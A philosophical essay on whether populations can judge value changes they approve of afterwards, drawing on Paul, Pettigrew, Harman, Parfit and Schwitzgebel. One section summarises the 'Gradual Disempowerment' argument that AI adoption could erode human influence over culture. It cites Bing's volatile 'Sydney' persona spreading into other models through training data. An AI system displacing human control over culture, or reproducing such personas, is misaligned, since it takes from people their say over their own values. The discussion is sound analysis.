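# Self-Endorsing Value Change: Can a Changed Population Judge Its Own Drift?

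## What it means for a change of values to approve of itself

Self-endorsing value change is a change in what people value that they approve of afterwards because they judge it by their new values. Philosophers have mostly studied it in individuals who must choose a career or a country knowing that the choice will change what they care about. It also happens to whole populations, usually without anyone choosing it, and then it is hard to say who is in a position to call the result a loss.

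Life insurance in the United States shows the pattern. *Human Values and the Market* (2010), a study of how the business spread, reports that many people rejected it as a profanation when insurers began putting a sum of money on a man's life in the nineteenth century. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, a product that critics had attacked as a gamble on human life became a widely praised way to secure a family's future, and the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who told this history in *Morals and Markets* (1979), traces the reversal to changing attitudes toward death, money, family and legacy. Someone who takes out a policy today feels responsible and has no sense of having overcome a scruple, even though, by the standard of the people who first refused, they have put a price on something that should not have one.

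### The terms

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many situations. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, treats values as the most abstract of four layers; the others are immediate wants, practical goals, and commitments about who one is. A preference is narrower. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) treats it as a mental state whose content is a comparison between two alternatives, with one ranked above the other. Someone who would rather lose a job than lie to keep it is probably expressing a value, but someone who prefers the aisle seat may not be.

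Endorsement is a person's considered approval of a value they hold or of the change that produced it. A good mood does not count as endorsement. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman makes a similar point in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), where being glad that one did something means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whatever one feels. A change is self-endorsing when people who judge it by the values it produced approve of it, whether or not their earlier values would have led them to approve.

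Value drift is change in a population's values that no one chose and that need not follow good reasons. The change may or may not be a loss. Hopster (2022) gives several examples in *Future value change*. Chastity has lost much of its moral weight in the Western world since the 1960s. English society treated illegitimate birth as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century and now attaches almost no moral significance to it. Sustainability became widely endorsed as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Few people in England today want the stigma on illegitimate children back, but we would expect that whether or not dropping it was an improvement.

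The earlier standpoint is the set of values people held before a change, and the later standpoint is the set they hold after it. Either standpoint can be used to judge the whole change.

### When a change of mind is not a change of values

People often change their minds for reasons unrelated to their values. A commuter who learns that the train is faster than the car starts to prefer the train, but she still wants to get home. A change in circumstances can also lead people to a different choice by the same standards. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish between preference changes that come from new information and "fundamental" ones, in which what a person wants changes without any new fact to explain it.

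The two are hard to distinguish in practice, as Stockholm's congestion charge shows. The city began charging drivers to cross into its centre in January 2006, against public opinion. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote on the charge. Excluding undecided respondents, 34% supported it just before it began, 53% after four months and 68% by 2011.

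Eliasson tested whether people came to support the charge because they saw traffic thin out, and found that this accounts for little of the shift. Beliefs about the charge's effect on congestion changed only slightly, and by 2010 and 2011 they had returned to roughly where they stood in 2004, while support stayed high. Even among residents who thought the charge had no effect, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point. People's circumstances don't explain the shift any better. Support among drivers who often paid rose from 15% to 53%, and support among people without a car followed the same curve.

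Stockholmers probably acquired few new values, if any. Eliasson's preferred account, which he admits is partly speculative, is that most residents had no settled attitude to congestion pricing and borrowed one from an issue they already cared about. When the debate was heated, they treated the charge as a matter of taxation, restrictions on drivers, or the environment. Later, after the charge had won a referendum and its revenue had been earmarked for a road tunnel, it looked more like a sensible technical measure. Each resident's standards could have stayed the same throughout. The life insurance case involves a more fundamental change, if Zelizer is right that attitudes to death and money themselves shifted.

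Eliasson nonetheless ends by asking whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose a policy that voters oppose, on the ground that the voters will like it afterwards.

### Two standpoints, two ways of life

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes a small-scale version of the problem. A woman called Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, but police work leaves so little room for self-direction that she would find it frustrating by her present values. However, people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she trains as a police officer, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her very slightly better than the conservation job would suit her as she is now. Pettigrew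 notes that people's values can also adapt without any decision on their part, when the culture around them changes and they gradually absorb its values.

The next example replaces Aneri with a population, and her two jobs with an old and a new way of life. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Old way of life | New way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged from the earlier standpoint | 8 | 3 |
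| Judged from the later standpoint | 4 | 9 |

Before the change, people rate the old way of life five points above the new one, and afterward they rate the new one five points higher. Neither group is mistaken about the facts, and each is right by its own values.

Nothing in the table guarantees that a point in the first row is worth the same as a point in the second, so we can't compare the 8 with the 9 and conclude that the population came out slightly ahead. Adding up the columns doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on the choice of scale, which is what is in dispute. As the scores stand, each way of life totals 12. If every score in the second row is doubled, which alters nobody's ranking, the new way of life wins by 21 to 16. Doubling the first row instead makes the old one win by 20 to 15.

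Pettigrew thinks a person can combine the rows by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In a later summary, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he grants that a person's duties to their other selves leave them considerable freedom in setting the weights. A population faces a further difficulty because the people who held the earlier values may all be dead.

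Some changes of values do not produce this table. Pettigrew also describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she had never written it, and her change would condemn itself. Another character, Giang, values seriousness and dislikes frivolity, yet wishes he were a little less like that, so his earlier standpoint already favours moving away from itself. One has to find out, for each change, whether it endorses itself and whether the people who went into it would have objected.

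### Why the later approval carries no news

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether some change of values was for the better, and asks the people who went through it. They approve. How much has she learned? That depends on how likely they were to approve if the change had been for the worse. In terms of probability:

odds that the change was good, given approval = prior odds × P(approval if good) / P(approval if bad)

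Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the change was good. If a good change would win approval 95% of the time and a bad one only 60%, approval raises her confidence to about 61%. If both figures are 95%, the fraction equals one and her confidence stays at 50%. The table describes the second case. The 9 in the bottom row comes from values that the change itself installed, and they would have produced a high score whether the change was good or bad.

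Expecting to be glad of a choice is a good guide in some decisions and useless in others. In Harman's everyday example, she is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works. That is a sound reason to work, because tomorrow she will care about much the same things as today and would regret a bad choice. In another of her examples, a man is considering joining the Army Reserves. He likes his habit of challenging authority and does not mind being called lazy. Service would make him tougher and more respectful, and he would come to value those traits and be glad he joined. But if he stays out, he will presumably be glad of that too, so expected gladness cannot settle his choice.

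People's later approval of a change may be beyond criticism and still be no guide to whether the change should have happened. They come to love particular people and to identify with the character they have acquired, so they can reasonably prefer the history that led there, even while admitting that another would have gone better. Harman discusses a case in which later approval is simply a mistake, a drug that makes people choose terribly and feel happy about it, but she denies that such approval is usually mistaken in this way.

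In *Transforming Others*, Dana Howard (2015) makes this point about decisions that people make on behalf of others. She retells the story of an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The son's gratitude does not justify what the father did. Howard argues that such reasoning considers only the future in which the deed is done, and she proposes consulting the attitudes the person would hold in every relevant future. This is an improvement, since it includes the attitudes the boy would have held if his legs had not been broken. But for a change like the one in the table, simply counting approvals produces a tie, because each future contains people who are content with it.

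However, approval is uninformative only to the extent that the change guarantees it. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in Stockholm and Gothenburg rose after the charges began, then fell slightly when the cities revised them. Because drivers could still disapprove, and sometimes did, their approval carries some information.

Self-endorsement is not a sign of loss either. People who grew up after the abolition of slavery approve of abolition, and they judge it by values that abolition helped to spread. The table fits them as well as it fits the clown. Zelizer's *Human values and the market* cites the sociologist Georg Simmel's account of how a belief system that allowed a price on human life gave way to one that set life above money. Slavery was among the arrangements where the older view lost. Life insurance then brought a price back in another form.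 People now endorse both the refusal to price a life and the willingness to insure one, and we cannot tell from their endorsement whether either change was a mistake.

### Culture without human hosts

For most of history, a culture's need for people to carry it on limited what it could do to them, as did their approval. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through the ordinary, piecemeal adoption of AI, without any system seizing power. Its chapter on culture treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, roughly as genes do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed human hosts, so useful variants tended to do well because their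 hosts did well. Harmful variants could spread only so far, because a community badly weakened by its own customs tended to lose out to its rivals, and the customs disappeared with it.

Kulveit and colleagues call this a guardrail and concede that it was far from perfect. It stopped the ruinous cases but let through much misery that communities could survive. It matters here because it did not depend on what the hosts thought, so a community that loved a disastrous custom could still collapse because of it.

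On their account, AI weakens the guardrail wherever culture used to need people. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture travelled, but people still had to make it, pass it on and choose what to keep. AI systems can increasingly do all of this, and once they do, cultural variants may flourish because machines reproduce them easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Speed is a separate worry, because societies have usually needed time to learn to resist harmful ideas, and faster cultural change gives them less of it. On this view, even AI systems that aimed only to please people could produce patterns that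 are both appealing and deeply harmful.

This argument rests on a proposed mechanism, and there is little evidence for it so far. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe the harm from Sydney as small. If the mechanism is real, however, it removes the check that never relied on approval and leaves approval in place.

Kulveit and colleagues define the alignment of a social system as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want. This works tolerably well for the economy, where one can see whether people who want coffee get it. But a culture helps shape what people want, so one that led people to want whatever it supplied would score perfectly. They acknowledge this problem in a footnote, noting that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of meaning wrong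 or incomprehensible. They respond by turning to welfare, since even if culture largely determines what people prefer, one can still study how different cultural patterns affect how well people fare.

The footnote does not explain what welfare is or who would assess it. Elsewhere Kulveit and colleagues admit that for many of these systems we "lack external reference points". In their January 2025 abstract, they describe AI weakening the implicit alignment of social systems with human "interests", but in *Position* (2025), the version they published at a machine-learning conference that July, they write "preferences" instead. The substitution may be harmless for an economy, but a culture forms the preferences themselves, so the choice of word determines whether a self-endorsing change could ever count as a loss.

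Anyone who wants to keep that possibility open needs a judge other than the later standpoint. There are six main candidates:

- the people the population used to be, judging by the values they held before the change;
- a process test, which asks how people acquired their new values and ignores whether they now like them;
- a list of capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something, such as to read or to be healthy;
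- measured outcomes, such as rates of illness, whatever people report about themselves;
- people who have lived on both sides of the change;
- another society, which did not go through it.

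## Becoming a parent: a choice that changes the chooser

Someone deciding whether to have a first child can expect to care about different things afterwards, partly because of the decision. The two-by-two table then applies to a single life, since the same person may rank two futures one way before becoming a parent and the opposite way after. L. A. Paul made the case a standard one in philosophy through her work on "transformative experience", her term for an experience that teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they value.

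### Why a childless person cannot preview parenthood

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, begins with the way prospective parents usually go about the decision. They picture life with a child and life without one, ask which would suit them better, and choose accordingly. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, describes much the same procedure. The chooser gives each possible outcome a value (or "utility") and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Paul argues that a person without children cannot do this:

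1. She wants to decide by what having a child would be like for her, so she needs a value for that experience.
2. There are experiences that nobody can know from the inside without having had them.
3. Having a first child is one of these.
4. So she cannot give the experience a value, even a rough one.
5. So she cannot rationally choose to have a child on this basis. She cannot rationally choose to stay childless on this basis either, because that choice requires the same missing number.

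Paul supports the argument with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what red looks like only when she first sees it, and until then she cannot tell whether the sight will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks a prospective parent is in the same position. Carrying a child, giving birth and first holding one's own newborn resemble nothing earlier in life, and looking after a niece does not set off the hormonal changes that new parents undergo. Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These rules don't help a prospective parent, who would still have to judge how bad each outcome is.

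Many experiences, such as Paul's example of a first taste of Vegemite, are new in this way without mattering much. Parenthood matters more because it may also replace a person's core preferences. In a footnote, Paul describes a prospective parent whose present preferences count against having a child but would change to favor it if she had one. Pettigrew, who writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt, has seen parenthood change some of his friends' preferences. They liked their friends as much as before, but now preferred spending time with their new child.

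A prospective parent doesn't know what parenthood will be like. Even if she did, she would still have two sets of values by which to judge it, the ones she holds now and the ones she would hold as a parent.

### What other parents can tell her

The obvious reply is that she could ask people who have children. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that Paul runs together knowing what an experience is like and knowing how good it is. Most people don't know what torture feels like, but they know they should avoid it. Dougherty and colleagues also imagine a fairground "Mystery Closet" that offers an experience almost nobody has had before. If thousands of customers have all said that they greatly valued it, and entry is free, it is rational to go in. A kindergarten teacher who enjoys caring for children and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts also has some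 evidence about how he would take to parenthood, because the two experiences are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports a related argument from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that people know in advance that parents lose sleep and money, and that many already know what that is like.

Paul considered survey evidence, which was mixed but mostly discouraging when she wrote. On many measures, parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives, and people who had never had children were about as satisfied as parents whose children had left home. A woman who went by the averages alone should probably stay childless, however much she wanted a child. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre. She imagines Sally, who has always believed a child would make her happy but gives up the idea because of the statistics. She then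 supposes the statistics pointed the other way and imagines Anne, who expects only misery from motherhood but has a child because the statistics favor it.

Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in Anne, because she has learned something about how well motherhood would satisfy her preferences and revised her expectations. They seem to be right about the problem of ignorance. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) adds a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

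Even if she could predict her feelings perfectly and knew that she would be delighted, the delight would still belong to the person she had become. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on the subject, Paul (2014) asks readers to imagine that all their friends have turned into vampires and love it. She thinks it suspect to rely on their word alone, because they now have vampires' preferences. In a passage that Dougherty and colleagues quote, one of the converts is a vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism. A vampire bit her against her will, and she too is now happy with the result.

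The Mystery Closet is open to the same doubt. If it contains a pleasant novelty, the customers' praise is excellent evidence, but if it changes people so that they like whatever they found inside, they would have praised it anyway. Parents know things that the childless don't, because they have lived both with and without children, but they judge parenthood by the values they have after the change. Dougherty and colleagues accept that a shift in preferences poses a problem for decision theory, but deny that the novelty of the experience makes it harder. That is a fair reply to Paul's numbered argument, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the two sets of values.

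### Choosing in order to find out

Paul advises people to choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. A woman who has a child in order to find out doesn't have to predict that she will enjoy being a parent, because she values the discovery even if it is unwelcome.

Few philosophers have accepted this proposal, and Villiger collects their reasons. Paul argues that the unknown experience of parenthood might be so good or so bad that it outweighs every other consideration, but she gives no reason why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery. If that value lies in how the discovery feels, it is as unknowable in advance as the rest of the experience. The proposal also gives little help to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as having a child and emigrating, since both would bring discovery.

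Paul could answer that people know how curious they are, and that someone might be more curious about one new life than the other. But that curiosity belongs to her present self. If she chooses on that basis, her present self settles the matter, and her future self may think curiosity was a poor reason to upend her life. Paul's proposal makes the choice possible, but it gives no reason why the present self's wish to know should outweigh what the future self has to live with.

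### Weighting the selves

Pettigrew counts both the values a person has before becoming a parent and those she would have afterward. In an essay on his book, he describes himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and he looks for a decision the whole collective could make. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, divides Pettigrew's method into two steps. The chooser first lists the values she might come to have and uses testimony and statistics to estimate how likely each is. She then takes a weighted average of all her selves' utilities.

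Take a woman who now scores childlessness 8 and parenthood 4. If she has a child, she will come to score parenthood 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay as they are and she will go on scoring childlessness 8. Let w be the weight of her present self, so that her future self has weight 1 − w:

parenthood = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

childlessness = 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Parenthood scores higher only if 9 − 5w is greater than 8, which means w must be below 0.2. Her future self must then count for more than four times as much as her present self.

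The calculation treats her change of values as certain. If there is a one-in-five chance that she will still score parenthood 4 after having the child, the expected score from her future self falls from 9 to 8, and parenthood cannot win at any weight.

It also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves. Pettigrew measures utilities by the gambles a person would accept. On a scale where the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 10, an outcome scores 7.5 if she is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. This lets us compare one self's scores with each other, but not with another self's. If each of the parent's points is worth 1.5 times as much, her 9 becomes 13.5 and the threshold for w rises from 0.2 to about 0.58. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the two scales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,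 Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful, and whether any method succeeds remains open.

Randell has a different objection to using gambles to measure value. Mountaineers value climbing partly because it is dangerous, and she thinks many life-changing choices likewise get some of their value from what the chooser risks. The method measures an outcome's value by comparing the outcome with gambles, on the assumption that chances have no value of their own, so it mismeasures outcomes that are valuable partly because of the risk. Pettigrew concedes that a person's willingness to take risks doesn't always match the strength of her desires, though he thinks it usually comes close.

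Paul also objects that he treats a woman's future self like another person whose interests she has to balance against her own. But anyone who saves for retirement does something similar, and few people find it alienating.

### Who sets the weight

According to orthodox decision theory, a rational person acts on her current preferences, so w is 1 and the woman stays childless. Pettigrew's example of Erik shows the problem with this. For an extra £50 this month, Erik's pension scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, so if only his present values count, he should consider paying, even though he will probably hate it at ninety.

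Setting w at 0 is no better, because it implies that anyone who would be happy enough as a vampire should become one. Harman gives the more ordinary example of a woman with four children who is barely coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. But if she did, she would love the child so much that she could not bear the thought of its not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence. A method that counted only her future selves, weighted by the strength of their preferences, would imply that she should have the baby.

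So w belongs somewhere in between, and the choice of principle matters a good deal. Equal weights give parenthood 6.5, well short of 8. Suppose instead that every adult year counts equally, from eighteen until death at eighty. A woman of thirty has spent twelve years with her present values and has fifty ahead of her, so those values get a weight of 12/62, or about 0.19, and she should have the child. At thirty-one, with nothing else changed, the weight is 13/62, or about 0.21, and she shouldn't.

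She could also set w herself, but that would repeat the original disagreement as one about weights. As she is now, she has every reason to keep w above 0.2, while the parent she might become would want it lower. Pettigrew spends about a third of his book on how to set the weights and still leaves people free to choose them within wide limits.

The best defence of that freedom is probably a requirement of consistency. Someone who lets her ninety-year-old self veto the theme park has to consider her parental self's view too, and she can't change the weights whenever they lead to a choice she thinks is wrong. This rules out some special pleading, but it still allows a weight of either 0.15 or 0.25, and on these numbers that difference determines whether she has a child.

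### Gladness and attachment

One might hope to avoid weights by asking which choice the prospective parent would later be glad of. Harman looks for a principle that could justify this and proposes one she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will not by then be worse informed or a worse judge. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, under which someone who knows what she will believe tomorrow on better evidence might as well believe it today.

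Harman thinks the principle for desires is false. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is deciding whether to conceive a child. If she does, she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited. She should still wait. Her later preference is reasonable because she loves the child, not because she has learned anything that bears on the decision. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same in the meantime, but people's attachments change.

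Harman says that the girl being glad either way is only part of the trouble. People who expect to be content with both options tend to conclude that they can't go wrong, but this girl can make the wrong choice.

Harman's more controversial case concerns parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. She holds that they should prefer to do so, although parents who decided against it may later be right to love their deaf son as he is and not wish him different. Some deaf adults reject the idea that hearing is better. Harman believes it is, but her objection to the principle relies only on the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer that their baby stay deaf.

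Harman thinks that being glad of a choice is not good evidence for it when the gladness comes from love, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. This is persuasive about the fourteen-year-old because readers already agree that she should wait, but they don't agree on whether a woman of thirty should. Harman means only to rule out one reason for having a child, leaving the woman to find others.

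The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives attachment a larger role in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that people who affirm something unreservedly, such as a child's life, are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist. The young mother cannot affirm her child's life in this way and also wish, on balance, that she had waited, although her decision may still have been a mistake. Wallace applies the same reasoning to comfortable lives that depend on unjust social arrangements. People attached to such a life end up affirming a history they would otherwise condemn.

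Harman's account of love suggests a limit to this. A parent can love her daughter and still wish that the daughter had been spared a terrible ordeal, even one that shaped her character. Wallace has a good answer when the daughter's existence is at stake, since she could have lived without the ordeal but not without being conceived. Harman also distinguishes two kinds of regret: wishing, all things considered, that one had acted otherwise, and recognising that something about the act was bad. The young mother can feel the second without the first. An investigator who asks changed people whether they would undo the change may therefore learn mostly about their attachments, and she might do better to ask what they think was bad about it.

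### The nobleman who binds himself

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tells her that if he loses these ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

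Most readers probably feel that the wife should keep her promise. But if the older man is a different person, it is unclear what entitles the young one to give away that man's land. The nobleman's best answer is that the land rightly belongs to the peasants, so neither man is entitled to keep it. That may well be true, but then the document's authority comes from the justice of the cause, not from having come first. A young reactionary could bind his later, more liberal self in the same way, and far fewer readers would side with him.

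The document also applies to every change of mind, whatever its cause. The older man might have grown greedy, or he might have watched a neighbour's land reform end in famine. His wife could allow for this difference by releasing him only if he had learned something new, and not if only his desires had changed. But she would then be judging the change herself, as a third party.

Pettigrew gives a milder version in which nobody looks corrupt. Fernando can sign up to a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He likes the idea now, but he expects that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. This change involves no loss of ideals, so it is much harder to say that his current preference should take priority.

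### When a population is transformed

A prospective parent faces a decision, but a population's values can drift without anyone deciding to change them. There may then be nobody to take Paul's advice about discovery, and nobody who foresees the change in time to draw up a document.

Policymakers sometimes choose on other people's behalf by using "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One test of a nudge is whether the people nudged think it legitimate. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew reports a worry that Paul raised with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change.

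People born after a cultural change never held the earlier values, so they can't remember them the way a new parent can remember preferring her evenings free. They haven't been through a transformative experience. Nearly all of them fall under Harman's warning about people who can't identify with who they would otherwise have been.

The weights are also harder to defend for a population. A woman's present and future selves share one life, so it makes sense to ask her to be fair to both. The generations of a population don't share a life in this way. If every generation counts equally and one generation with the old values is followed by ten with the new, the old values get a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. With scores like the prospective parent's, the new way of life would win comfortably because it lasted. Giving the first generation a fixed share of the weight, however many people come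 later, would protect the old values, including any that deserved to disappear.

Binding later generations is also different from binding oneself. Fernando will at least be the man who agreed to the pension scheme. A generation that writes its values into a constitution binds people who never agreed to it, so it can't accuse them of breaking their own promise.

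## Two centuries of moral change: progress, or drift that looks like progress

Two hundred years ago, slavery was legal across much of the Americas, women could not vote in any national election, and educated Europeans commonly believed that some races were fit to rule others. Few people defend any of this today. Most would call the change moral progress, though their approval alone cannot show that it was.

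### A random walk seen from its latest step

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts two theories of moral change. He imagines twenty-six values, A to Z, each of which a society can hold at any strength from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and treat it as a great good, while another might put it at −0.3 and think that people ought to favour their own race. On the Arc of History theory, each value has a best setting, and over long periods cultures tend to move towards it, slowly and with relapses. On the Random Walk theory, the settings shift at random and nothing improves, but people endorse the values they have ended up with.

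Schwitzgebel's sceptic points out that anyone who accepts the mainstream values of their own time will find those values closer to the truth than earlier ones. That is nearly true by definition. Someone raised with the values of ancient Sparta, or of a Virginia plantation before the Civil War, would think today's values had gone wrong.

A small calculation shows how convincing the illusion can be. Suppose that a value moves by 0.1 every generation, up or down with equal probability. The ups and downs partly cancel, so its typical distance from where it began grows with the square root of the number of generations, n:

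typical distance = 0.1 × √n

("Typical" means the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared distance over many such walks.) The formula applies both backwards and forwards from the present.

| Generations from today | 16 back | 9 back | 4 back | 1 back | Today | 1 ahead | 4 ahead | 9 ahead | 16 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from today's value | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

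The walk isn't heading toward any particular set of values, yet a historian who looked only at the left half of the table would see opinion steadily approach her own over four centuries. A historian sixteen generations earlier would have seen the same pattern in the centuries before her. Both should expect values to move away from theirs afterwards.

A single value moves erratically, with about a one-in-five chance of being exactly where it started after sixteen generations. When twenty-six values move independently, their random movements tend to average out, and the overall distance from the present shrinks much more reliably as the present approaches. A random walk would therefore also produce a past that differs from us on many issues at once, so those differences don't help show progress. The past would appear to approach our values whether or not anything had improved, which makes that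 appearance no better as evidence than the later approval of people whom a change has reshaped.

People do not always flatter the present, of course. Schwitzgebel mentions the perennial complaint that the young fall short of some imagined past ideal.

### Telling drift from direction

Schwitzgebel thinks that evidence could, in principle, separate the two theories. If there is an arc, cultures should tend to move toward certain values and keep them. For example, if the right setting for a value is +0.8, cultures that start near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and a culture that starts at −0.6 should gradually move toward it, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. If values wander at random, no setting should be hard to leave, and a trend in one culture should be matched by opposite trends elsewhere. To test this, researchers would need to survey moral values across many cultures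 over centuries or, better, millennia. They could then check whether societies that come to value democratic representation keep valuing it, and whether those that reject the worst kinds of racism ever slide back.

A trend lasting two centuries would not be enough to show progress. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggests a random walk with momentum, in which a value that has been rising for a while becomes more likely to keep rising. The initial direction is random, but the result looks just like an arc of progress. Schwitzgebel agrees, so he would rather compare cultures than follow a single one, since momentum should carry separate cultures in different directions. This only works if the cultures are separate, which is hard to claim of societies that have traded with, conquered and imitated one another for the last two centuries.

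The philosopher François Kammerer raised another difficulty in a reply that Schwitzgebel added on the day he published. History might have a direction unrelated to morality. Kammerer's example is "Capitalist Dominance", on which values shift towards whatever suits capitalism. The survey could therefore refute the random walk without showing that anything had improved.

### The kink at the present day

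People often cite past moral change to argue that we should leave our descendants free to change our values. A commenter on the economist Robin Hanson's post *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if our culture had not changed since 1500. Most people alive then would have been horrified by women voting or a black man as president. The commenter doesn't see why our horror at the world of 2500 deserves more respect.

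David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this argument rests on a "moral optical illusion". He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that people who measure progress by distance from current standards will always find the past worse the further back they look. They then extend the line and expect the future to be better still. Duvenaud says the line should instead have a kink at the present day, as the table above does. After that point, he says, values will look "alien and wrong" to us, however pleased our descendants are with them.

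Duvenaud concludes that we should want to lock in our present values, at least in a broad form that leaves out local detail. He adds that if people are content for a value to change, it is unclear in what sense the value is theirs. This seems too strong. A person can care about justice and also hope to be corrected about what it requires. He allows for this by saying that moral progress is then the value she wants to lock in. But then she has to tolerate much that looks alien now, and she can't tell from the kink which parts to resist.

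His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replies that the argument works only if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If there are such facts, he says, locking in today's morality could be like locking in the natural sciences of the year 1000. Duvenaud answers that this makes little practical difference, because the successors he worries about are AI systems shaped by competition, and he expects competition to favour those that care about growth, whatever the moral truth is.

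That is a reasonable worry about one way values could change, but it is separate from the point about the kink. Even if the Arc of History theory is right, future values move away from ours unless we are already at the end of the arc. A medieval bishop would have found our values alien whether they were better or worse than his. So we can't infer loss from the strangeness of future values, or progress from the strangeness of past ones.

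### Better treatment and mere difference

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that some values are progressing while others are drifting. He thinks the clear cases of progress are those in which people who were once treated badly are now treated better. He imagines asking people from any period whether an enslaved man would be better off free if freeing him left society no worse off, and he thinks almost everyone would say yes. Defenders of slavery mostly claimed either that certain kinds of people were better off enslaved, which was false, or that slavery benefited others enough to justify it.

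Armstrong finds no such direction in other values. Many people in the past would be appalled at how rarely we see our second cousins and how meekly we let courts defend our honour. Cultures also differ over how much honesty to give up for tact, or how much pride a person should have, and he sees no reason to think they are getting closer to the right answer. He calls it "degeneration" when these values move away from ours, and expects this to continue alongside further progress.

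This distinction helps with the problem of the two standpoints. On abolition, people before and after the change could agree that the freed man is better off, so they have common ground to argue from. A duellist and a modern citizen who disagree about honour may have no such common ground. Some of the disagreement over slavery was also about facts. Someone who turns against slavery because he gives up a false belief about what enslaved people are capable of hasn't necessarily changed his values.

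But correcting the facts would not have persuaded everyone. Abolition took something away from slaveholders, and some people valued the racial hierarchy for its own sake. One defender of slavery told white Southerners who owned no slaves that their colour was a title of nobility. Armstrong grants that racism can become a value in its own right, though he suspects it may have started as an excuse. A committed racist could accept that abolition was good for the enslaved and still deny that it was progress. Answering him requires the further premise that the interests of the enslaved count as much as his.

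### Reasons, and the people who were left out

Some philosophers think that reason supplies this premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Peter Singer holds that people who reason consistently and set aside loyalty to their own group will arrive at equal consideration for everyone. He credits this kind of reasoning with much of the move away from racism and sexism. Thomas Nagel takes a similar view of slavery. He thinks people in any century could have recognised that if they had a reason to object to being dominated, others had the same reason. But he argues that the case for freedom of religion was beyond the reach of people living under feudalism, who had no modern idea of the individual's independence from the state.

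If the reasons against slavery were available all along, why did they take so long to work? Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people widely believed the slave trade was wrong long before Britain abolished it, and that feelings of collective honour and shame finally moved them to act. He says the same of footbinding in China. His account counts against the idea that better arguments caused the change. It also makes the change look less self-endorsing, because if Appiah is right, many people condemned the slave trade by values they held while it continued.

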